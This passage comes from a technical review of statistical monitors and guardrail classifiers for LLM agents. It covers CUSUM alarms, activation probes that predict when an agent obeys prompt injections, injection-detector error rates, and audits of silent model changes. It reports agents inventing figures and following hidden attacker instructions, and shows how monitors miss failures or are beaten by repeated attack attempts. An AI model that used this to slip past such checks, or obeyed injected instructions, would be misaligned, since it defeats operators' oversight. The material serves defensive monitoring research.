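The definition of a healthy run was also specific to the model. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model and applied to a Llama model doing the same tasks had an AUC of 0.53 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's runs, the AUC was 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore has to collect new healthy runs before the alarms are reliable.

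Failures that nobody had introduced were even harder for the monitor to detect. In 30 runs at a high temperature, the agents failed 11 times, including seven silent stops and three invented figures. The monitor caught one of the invented figures, and it ranked failed runs as no more suspicious than healthy ones. Even with a baseline from the same temperature, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checks for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven silent stops.

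### Fixed checks and repair

Dubey also wrote checks that need no baseline. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. On the same runs, the two checks together caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 (17%).

Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 4.6%. Such checks suit tasks with a known list of calls and an answer that follows from them by arithmetic, but nobody can write one for a free-form complaint.

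The fixed checks, not the CUSUM, raised the alarms in the main repair experiment. The software returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. A plain second attempt recovered 16% of the 55 wrong runs. When the software also named the check that had failed, the agent recovered 45%, which raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. The comparison with a plain second attempt gave a p-value of 0.0005, small enough to remain significant after correction for the five repair methods tested.

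Giving the agent the details of the fault, often including the correct total, recovered 36%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the re-check itself, and Dubey concludes that it doesn't come from handing over the answer.

Repairs after CUSUM alarms were less successful. In 25 runs with introduced failures, a second attempt helped only when the agent had changed its goal, and it helped in four of those five cases. A broken tool returned the same broken result on the second attempt. The alarm still had some value for agents stuck in a loop, since it ended their runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

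### Good ranking with few usable alarms

A method can have a respectable AUC and still detect almost no failures at a low false alarm rate, as happened on AFTraj-2K. The AUC compares every failed run with every healthy one, whereas the alarm threshold for a low false alarm rate depends only on the few healthy runs with the highest scores.

Suppose 8% of healthy runs score higher than every failed run, and all other healthy runs score lower than every failed run. The AUC is 0.92. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate lies above the scores of all the failed runs, so its power is zero. A threshold with a 10% false alarm rate lies below them, so it catches every failure.

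*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found gaps of this kind in monitors based on activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's result contains hidden instructions from an attacker. A simple classifier used the agent's activations from just after that result arrived to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Each case was ten attempts at the same task.

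A monitor that averaged the activations had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts. At the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate per case, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 7.6%. It raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than needed to keep to the 5% rate on these test cases.

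Gao's main monitor used only the last token's activations. It caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold, but at 10% it also flagged 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets had different user tasks, and the threshold set on the calibration cases evidently did not suit the test cases.

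Adding activations to a text-based classifier did help on two other tasks. At the 5% threshold, it raised detection from 38% to 64% for recognising high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse a request. Both combined monitors had AUCs above 0.93 but still missed the 80% detection rate Gao had required.

Training a classifier for a high AUC can make it less useful to the operator. For the refusal task, Gao retrained the classifier to separate cases only at low false alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had seen the test results before retraining, and a similar attempt at the 5% threshold made detection worse, so the result shows that this kind of retraining can help but not that it does so reliably.

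Gao credits PrefixGuard with showing that good ranking does not guarantee useful first alarms at low false alarm rates. The September 2026 version of PrefixGuard supports a closely related point about timing. Huang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on labelled runs from four benchmarks to predict failure within a chosen number of steps. The network ranked risky moments better than the older methods in all 24 settings. At a nominal 10% false alarm rate per run, it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

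On three of the benchmarks, two of the older methods had higher detection rates than PrefixGuard, between 81% and 100%, but their alarms came just before the run ended, when stopping it could save little. Huang and colleagues had not yet measured performance on unfamiliar tasks or agents, where Dubey's and Gao's thresholds failed.

### Steps, runs and tasks

A 5% false alarm rate can be per step, per run or per task. False alarms add up over the steps of a run as they did over the bank's daily tests. At 5% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in ten independent steps and 64% in 20. If the steps are dependent, the chance for ten steps can be anywhere between 5% and 50%. To determine the rate per run, the operator needs to know which test steps belong to the same run, however many steps are tested.

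Lowering the false-alarm limit for each step is an awkward remedy because the right limit depends on the length of the run. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 5%, a run of 20 independent steps would need a limit of 0.26% per step, while a run of four would need 1.3%. Setting the threshold from the maximum scores of whole runs accounts for both run length and dependence between steps.

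A task can also contain several runs. If the shop's software retries a failed refund, one customer's request may produce three runs and three chances of a false alarm. Gao's ten attempts per case are an extreme example, and Gao found that results changed sharply with the number of attempts counted. The rates from AgentDojo therefore don't apply to a service that makes one attempt per request.

The choice of unit also determines how much calibration data there is. On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents that use business software through a browser, Gao's test set contained 2,237 steps from 173 runs. Many of these runs were variations on the same task, so only 28 independent task templates had safe runs in the test set, and 23 in the calibration set. The formula for e-valuator's threshold applies here too. At 95% confidence, it requires 59 units for a 5% false alarm rate and 29 for 10%, and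 the lowest rate that 23 units can support is 12%.

Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold on that benchmark, although the monitor's AUC was 0.87. It raised no alarms, and a careless report could have presented this as a false alarm rate of zero.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that advise on machine maintenance, compares thresholds calibrated on short windows of time with thresholds calibrated on each engine's whole history. On two engine data sets, only the whole-history thresholds met their false alarm target. The 5% target required at least 19 histories. E-valuator requires 59 because its guarantee holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set in use, while ConfGuard's holds on average over calibration sets. A third data set, from a single type of industrial equipment, had only two histories, too few for calibration.

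## Experiments on learned guardrail classifiers, alone and with statistical calibration

Dubey's fixed checks caught most failures, but only in tasks where someone could write down the rule. A guardrail classifier distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable text using labelled examples or a written policy, so it can also judge free-form answers, such as a reply to a complaint.

### How a guardrail classifier is built

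*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. The first is a small language model that developers fine-tune (train further) on texts labelled safe or unsafe. The model outputs the probability that a text is unsafe, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Such classifiers are fast and cheap, but developers have to label new examples and train again to cover a new policy or kind of attack.

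The second design is a larger language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, trained on a fixed list of forbidden categories. It reads the conversation and writes its verdict as text. The third is a general-purpose model that gets its policy from a system prompt and outputs one word, "block" or "allow". An operator can change that policy in minutes, but small edits to the prompt can change verdicts unintentionally.

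Guardrail classifiers differ greatly in how much computation they need. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (adjustable weights), while Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Llama Guard 3 needs about 90 times as much.

An operator can turn Llama Guard's verdict into a score by reading the probability that the model gives to the word "safe", and flag the text if this probability is below a threshold. But according to Jawad and colleagues, deployed detectors often return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level. Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't offer token probabilities, and OpenAI's doesn't offer them for its reasoning models. The operator can still ask these models to write down a probability, though the answers tend to be round numbers.

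### What published error rates mean

A classifier misses some bad texts and blocks some acceptable ones, so judging it requires both error rates. Jawad and colleagues tested four existing classifiers on prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model. In the BIPIA data set, the instructions are hidden in otherwise ordinary documents, while the Deepset data set contains direct attempts by users. For comparison, the last row shows a general-purpose model with a short hand-written prompt.

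| Classifier | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless texts blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 88% | 12% | 55% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 13% | 22% | 7% | 86% |
| Google's Model Armor | 94% | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, hand-written prompt | 38% | 7% | 35% | 3% |

On BIPIA, ProtectAI's classifier blocked 12% of the attacks and 12% of the harmless documents, which is no better than blocking documents at random. On Deepset, Prompt Guard 2 blocked 93% of the attacks but also 86% of the harmless prompts, four times its false positive rate on BIPIA.

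These results use each classifier's own decision rule, and another threshold might have given a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The Deepset test had only 55 attacks and 77 harmless prompts, so small differences there mean little. Both data sets are public, and a classifier trained on similar examples would score better here than in use. Even so, the results vary enough between two versions of the same task that an operator should measure both error rates on their own traffic before relying on published ones.

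A single accuracy figure is even less informative. PIGuard correctly classified about 86% of the BIPIA texts, half of which were attacks. If only one document in 1,000 contained an attack, its accuracy would stay the same, but by the base-rate arithmetic described earlier, only 0.6% of the documents it blocked would contain one. At that rate, a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

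### Scores for unfinished answers

An operator may want to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. But the same first ten tokens can often lead to either a harmful answer or a harmless one, so a yes-or-no verdict at that point is partly a guess. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be harmful.

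For each beginning, a model generated 16 continuations, and the training target is the share that a judge found harmful. The guard receives the 50 most likely tokens at each position, weighted by their probabilities, rather than only the token that the model picked.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the estimate and the target, so lower is better. For answers by Qwen3-8B to one set of prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.014, equivalent to a typical error of 12 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-stream, an open guard designed for unfinished text, scored 0.115, equivalent to 34 points. Averaged over three models and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard's Brier score was about 91% lower than Llama Guard 3's and 81% lower than ShieldGemma's.

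The comparison favours ProbGuard because the same procedure produced the training and test targets, and the training and test prompts came from the same three collections. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were built to label text, not to forecast how it will continue. A share estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so much of ProbGuard's remaining error may be noise in the targets.

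In a further test of six kinds of attack, ProbGuard stopped at least 99% of each kind after ten tokens. The test prompts were all harmful, so the test didn't measure how often the guard would interrupt a harmless answer.

If ProbGuard's estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the answers it scores at 20% risk will turn out harmful. But calibration alone doesn't determine what share of harmless answers a given threshold will stop, so an operator who wants to stop no more than 1% of them still has to set the threshold on a calibration set.

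### One threshold compared with a sequential test

When every step has such a score, the simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. E-valuator instead trains a separate classifier for each step to weigh the whole sequence of scores. Schirmer and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of the two approaches.

The experiments compared four monitors using the same scores and the same calibration set. Two monitors each used a single threshold. One threshold was set by conformal risk control to limit the average false alarm rate. The other was stricter, set so that the bound on false alarms would hold with high probability for the calibration set in use. The other two monitors were versions of e-valuator, one with the theoretical limit of $1/\alpha$ and one with a limit set from calibration data.

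The first experiment used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps. Over ten repetitions, three of the monitors kept to their false alarm targets, but e-valuator with the limit of $1/\alpha$ exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. It also had the highest power at low targets, but exceeding a false alarm target gives a monitor an unfair advantage in power.

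The calibrated e-valuator and the stricter single threshold had about equal power. The threshold with the average guarantee had somewhat more power than the stricter one, as theory predicts. The methods differed more in delay, with both single thresholds raising their correct alarms about halfway through the solution and the e-valuators raising theirs much later. In some settings, though, the e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions.

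Delay here is the share of steps completed before the alarm, averaged over the failures the monitor caught. As with Itkin's detectors, leaving out the misses favours a monitor that catches only the easy cases. Single thresholds therefore give earlier alarms on average, but the comparison does not show that they are earlier on the same solutions.

In Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, e-valuator had about twice the power of a plain threshold on HotpotQA and ended failing runs on mathematics problems sooner. The quality of the verifiers may explain the disagreement. Sadhuka and colleagues used weak verifiers, so a single low score meant little and there was more to gain from combining scores. With a strong verifier, one very low score may be enough evidence. A single threshold is also easier to calibrate, because e-valuator needs enough long runs to train a classifier for the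 late steps.

### A monitor is only as good as its score

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with a score that takes almost no extra computation, the lowest log-probability that Mistral gave to any token in the step. At a false alarm target of 30%, the monitors had a power above 0.9 with the trained verifier and about 0.5 with token probabilities, while flagging solutions at random would have had a power of 0.3. A score computed from all the candidate tokens at each position did no better than the lowest log-probability.

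A false alarm rate of 30% is tolerable only for a model that fails often. Mistral got 74% of its solutions wrong, so a monitor with a power of 0.9 would be right about 90% of the time when it flagged a solution as wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a monitor with the same false alarm rate that caught every wrong solution would flag 10 wrong solutions and 27 correct ones out of every 100 solutions checked.

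The second experiment dealt with harmful text. For FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on the same data set to detect harm token by token, and power was close to 1. For a collection of conversations from Anthropic in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the verifier was Llama Guard, which had no special training for unfinished conversations, and power stayed below 0.8. The single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, and the calibrated e-valuator had the highest on the conversations. The single thresholds again raised alarms earlier on both data sets.

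Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs training for its task. That is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in other ways. One has single exchanges, and the other has long conversations labeled by how successful the attack seemed. Isolating the effect of training would require running both verifiers on the same data.

An operator can also use a single threshold to limit missed detections by calibrating it on wrong solutions instead of correct ones. The thresholds kept the miss rate at the chosen level, but caused many false alarms when that level was low. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude than for Mistral, which Schirmer and colleagues associate with Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share can't raise the rate directly, because the rate is calculated only over correct solutions. A strong model's few mistakes may look more like correct work. Claude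 also provides fewer wrong solutions for calibration, which makes the threshold more cautious.

A single threshold for all steps doesn't account for any tendency of the scores to rise or fall as an answer gets longer. If correct solutions normally score lower towards the end, most false alarms will occur there, and the threshold will be less sensitive than it could be at the start. Schirmer and colleagues suggest using a separate threshold for each step as future work.

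### Classifiers with only a few distinct scores

Calibration is less useful when many texts share the same score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used three classifiers to detect unwanted email, 29% of it phishing and the rest spam. People wrote these emails, but the threshold method is the same for a model's outputs. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. One threshold came from ordinary tuning on a validation set, and the other from conformal p-values on 2,000 legitimate emails.

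| Classifier | Distinct scores | Tuned: false alarms | Tuned: unwanted emails caught | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: unwanted emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o had to state a probability and used only about ten different values, so any change in the threshold adds or removes a large block of emails at once. For GPT-4o, the available thresholds gave a false alarm rate of 0.1% or 1.5%. The conformal method had to use the threshold with the 0.1% rate, at which the classifier missed almost half of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this purpose.

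Two common methods of rescaling a classifier's scores to behave more like probabilities made no difference for Claude and GPT-4o. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so emails that shared a score still share one afterwards.

Claude's fivefold reduction in false alarms probably overstates how much conformal calibration contributed. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold that met the 1% target there would have flagged at most 17 of them. With a true rate of 4%, it would normally have flagged about 68. Chance can't explain that difference if the validation and test emails came from the same mix. The tuned threshold may instead have fallen on a score shared by many emails and flagged them all. If so, a more careful rule for ties might have produced the same threshold as the conformal method, though without a guarantee.

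GPT-4o performed better when it produced more distinct scores. Bista and colleagues asked it three times at a higher temperature and averaged the answers. This gave 105 different scores and caught 73% of the unwanted emails with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, at three times the cost. Using the original scores and breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could pass one day and not the next.

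The p-values also allow graded responses. In the scheme that Bista and colleagues propose, a p-value above 0.10 means no action, one between 0.005 and 0.10 means review by an analyst or a specialist, and one of 0.005 or less means automatic blocking. With 5,000 acceptable answers a day, the shop could expect to block up to 25 of them and send up to 475 more to its staff. A busy shop would want a lower p-value threshold for human review.

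The guarantee covers only emails like those in the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target.

### Certified prompts for judges without a score

A judge that replies only "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues adjust the prompt instead. They limit the share of attacks that the judge misses, and then try to let through as many harmless texts as possible. The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

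1. An automatic optimiser writes 20 prompts, using only the training examples.
2. The judge applies each prompt to separate labelled examples. From the number of missed attacks, the method computes an upper bound on the prompt's true miss rate. The bounds are strict enough to hold for all 20 prompts together with 90% confidence.
3. Among the prompts with a bound below the target, the method picks the one that lets through the most harmless texts.

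The fewer labelled attacks there are, the smaller the share of them a prompt may miss. For a target of 10%, a prompt may miss at most 67 of the 903 attacks set aside in BIPIA (7.4%) and at most five of the 149 set aside in Deepset (3.4%).

The simpler method found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings. The second method found one in all 12, because it rewrites prompts in response to their errors. Reusing the same certification data would ordinarily make the bounds invalid, since the search could adapt to chance features of those examples. The method therefore gives the search only limited information about the certification results.

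With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a target of 20%, the second method's prompt missed 11% of BIPIA's attacks and blocked 14% of harmless documents. PIGuard also blocked 14% of harmless documents but missed 15% of attacks, though with 294 attacks that difference could be chance. With a target of 10%, the certified prompt missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless documents.

Jawad and colleagues also repeated the experiment on 50 random divisions of the data. Every prompt that the method certified stayed within its target on the test data, although the method guarantees this only 90% of the time. The bounds are therefore conservative, so the method may flag some harmless texts unnecessarily.

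They also tested outputs. A hand-written prompt missed 52% of disclosures of personal information, such as the shop's leaked address. The prompts certified at a 30% target missed 15% and 22%, and blocked 3% to 4% of harmless replies. Three ordinary prompt optimisers missed only 12% to 13%, so certification provided a guarantee here but did not produce a better judge.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. In a separate test, the attacker could submit up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks. At least one version got through for 80% of the attacks with a prompt from an ordinary optimiser, and for at most 7% with the prompt certified at 10%. But that prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents, which probably accounts for much of its resistance.

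### A certificate that relies on the guard itself

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guard to correct an answer while the model writes it. The guard scores the text after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the score is too high, the model goes back to the end of the previous claim and writes a new continuation. If it gets stuck, the method adds random noise to the model's internal state so that the next attempts differ more.

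Going back claim by claim took about seven seconds per prompt, and less than five when the guard reused its earlier computations. Writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds. Going back claim by claim also produced answers that the guard rated as safer.

Kang and colleagues then use a calibration set to calculate an upper bound on the average risk. In tests with two Llama models and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the measured risk stayed below the bound. However, they define risk as the guard's estimate that the answer is unsafe. Because the same guard also filters the answers, a harm it doesn't detect is neither filtered out nor counted in the risk.

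Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method without the added noise produces the model's original distribution restricted to the answers that the guard accepts. Suppose 10% of the model's original answers are harmful, and the guard assigns a risk of 1 to 80% of the harmful answers and 0 to all other answers. The guard then accepts 92 of every 100 original answers, and two of those 92 are harmful. As the calibration set grew, the certified risk would approach zero, but 2.2% of the method's answers would still be harmful. To certify actual harm, the operator would need people to label a sample of the filtered answers.

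One assumption is that an answer with an unsafe beginning is unsafe as a whole. This assumption can fail when an answer quotes a dangerous claim to refute it. The method would then remove the quotation before the model could write the refutation.

### When certification fails

Some error targets are impossible for any classifier or threshold to meet. Kotte studied structured outputs whose correctness a program can check, such as lists of names and short factual answers. The results concern correctness rather than harm, but the mathematics is the same. The study covered six open models, eight data sets and six confidence scores, in 716 combinations with error targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful statistical method, based on betting, certified 80 of them, or 11%.

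Most of these were tasks where the model already made few errors. Errors averaged 3% in extracting data fields and between 33% and 80% in the other seven data sets. Under the formula given earlier, the system must withhold many answers when the average is that high.

A better score can bring the system closer to the minimum that this formula gives. The best general score came from asking the model ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed. Excluding field extraction, its AUC was 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 for a token-probability score on the same tasks. Combining several scores certified nothing that a single score hadn't already.

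Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one data set and used them on another. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The models had average error rates of 40% to 84% on the new data, so any method would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers to meet the target. A threshold that adjusted itself after each released answer also missed the target in 14 cases, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried.

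A betting monitor that was given the correct result for every answer, including those it withheld, met the target in all 16 cases. Kotte proves that no method can give the same guarantee for arbitrary changes in the data if it gets feedback only on released answers. Such a method has no feedback on the new data until it releases some answers, and those may already violate the target. An operator who withholds doubtful answers should have people check some of the withheld answers.

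### The four approaches compared

The table compares the approaches as an operator would normally use them. Calibration doesn't change how well a classifier recognises bad outputs, so the approaches in the last two columns differ mainly in the labels they require and in what their error rates mean.

| | Control charts | Outlier scores | Classifiers alone | Calibrated classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
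| Question answered | Has the stream changed? | Is this output unlike the baseline? | Does this output break the policy? | Does this output break the policy, at a chosen error rate? |
| Labels needed | None for refusals, length or cost; some for accuracy | Acceptable outputs only | Good and bad examples for training; none for a prompted judge | In addition, at least 99 acceptable outputs for a 1% false alarm rate, or bad outputs to limit misses |
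| Novel failures | Detected if they are frequent and affect the score | Detected if they look unusual | Often missed unless they resemble the training data or fit the written policy | As for classifiers alone |
| Deliberate evasion | A few bad outputs leave the chart unchanged | Fluent, ordinary-looking text passes | Repeated attempts raise the miss rate sharply | The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adapts |
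| Delay | Days or weeks for small changes | None if the check precedes release | None for finished answers; often half the answer or more for unfinished ones | As for classifiers alone |
| Cost | Very low once the score exists | One embedding per output | One or more passes through a model with 86 million to several billion parameters | The same, plus labelling and recalibration after each update |
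| What the error figure guarantees | An average time between false alarms, if the baseline is accurate and the assumptions about dependence hold | A false alarm rate, if a calibration set determines the threshold | Nothing beyond the test data | A limit on false alarms or misses, for outputs like those in the calibration set |

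## Audits of whether a model behind an interface has changed

Operators have to recalibrate a guardrail when the model changes, but those who rent a model through a vendor's interface may not know when that happens. The vendor can train the model further, add hidden instructions, or save money by quantizing the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits.

An auditor can look for such changes by sending the same prompts to the interface at two different times, or to two providers that claim to serve the same model. The auditor then uses a two-sample test to assess whether both sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. Because the prompts are fixed, changes in what users ask can't affect the result. In real traffic, a product recall could raise the refusal rate of the shop's agent even if the model stayed the same. However, an auditor who uses 25 fixed prompts learns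 only about the responses to those 25.

### From accuracy to whole distributions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on fixed prompts. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study measured the effect of a known update rather than detecting an undisclosed one.

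Two models can have equal accuracy and still write very different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole responses. Their null hypothesis is that the endpoint (a provider's address for one model) gives every response with the same probability as a trusted reference copy. They measure the distance between the two distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

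$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(Y,Y')] + E[k(Z,Z')] - 2E[k(Y,Z)].$$

$Y$ and $Y'$ are two reference responses to a prompt, $Z$ and $Z'$ are two responses from the endpoint, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two responses are. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", the reference answers "yes" 50% of the time, the endpoint answers "yes" 80% of the time, and $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.68, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two distributions were equal.

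Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. To get a p-value, the auditor can pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and find how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the original split did. This works because the responses to each prompt are exchangeable if nothing has changed.

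The simulations used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten responses per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although none of the prompts involved code.

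Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At the 1% significance level, chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one failure. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned the results before publication.

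Failing the test doesn't establish that a provider cheated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large MMD distances between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, which it attributes to different software for running the model. It also finds that the test's power to detect quantization of a smaller model was below 20% and usually near 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. The 77.4% is therefore a poor guide to the test's power on other models and kinds of quantization.

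### A test for one behaviour

An auditor may care about only one kind of change. Richter and colleagues score each response from 0 to 1 on a behaviour such as toxicity and compare the distributions of the scores. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the auditor can allow small changes.

The test is an e-process. The old and new versions answer the same prompt, receive scores $b$ and $b'$, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

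$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the old version than to those typical of the new one. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so wealth can't become negative. The distance between the two versions is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ over all allowed networks. Under the null hypothesis this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so the average factor is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1. The test again raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, with the same 5% guarantee.

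The test divides the bettor's wealth by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each bet. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, this reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the bettor comes out ahead only if the two versions differ enough for the bets to multiply the wealth by more than that.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0038 because it was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Few auditors could say what a distance of that size means for users, but they can set a tolerance the same way, by measuring the distance produced by a change they already accept.

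The number of prompts needed depended on the size of the change:

- **Safety training removed, no tolerance.** For the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. Versions further from the original needed fewer prompts.
- **Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, tolerance 0.0038.** With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected increased toxicity in all five fine-tuned models in every run.
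- **A better translation model, tolerance 0.0072.** The test distinguished Aya-23-8B from Llama 3 in nearly every run after 100 prompts. The tolerance was the distance that adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts would cause.

The second experiment also showed the value of testing a behaviour that an update wasn't meant to affect. The most toxic model had been fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a model that developers had trained to refuse less.

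When the model had not changed, fewer than 5% of runs gave a false alarm. With only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm for each, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment is. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers.

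### Log-probabilities of a single token

Tests on text need many responses because each one gives little information about the underlying probabilities. If an update raises the probability of a token from 50% to 51%, an auditor who sees only the sampled token needs about 39,000 responses from each version for 80% power at the 5% level. Some interfaces also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The same update changes that token's log-probability by 0.02, which an auditor could detect from a few responses if the measurements were precise enough.

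Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities, partly because the server processes each one together with other users' requests. The method therefore averages over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two samples, the statistic is

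$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\bar a_i - \bar a_i'|,$$

where $K$ is the number of different tokens returned. Random splits of the pooled responses again give the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are fine-tuned, with anywhere from one step on one example to 512 steps, and others have deleted weights or added random noise. They applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

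| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which needs less compute and alters the weights much less. In the one model measured, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

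The confidence intervals of the first two AUCs overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the overall difference in accuracy. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the token counts, cover one response per prompt per hour. At that rate, a test on ten responses would need ten hours of data from each version.

Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and reported a change if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were on open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public.

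Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The alarm rule has no proven false alarm rate. It also compares each day with the one before, so, like other monitors with a moving baseline, it could miss a gradual change. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

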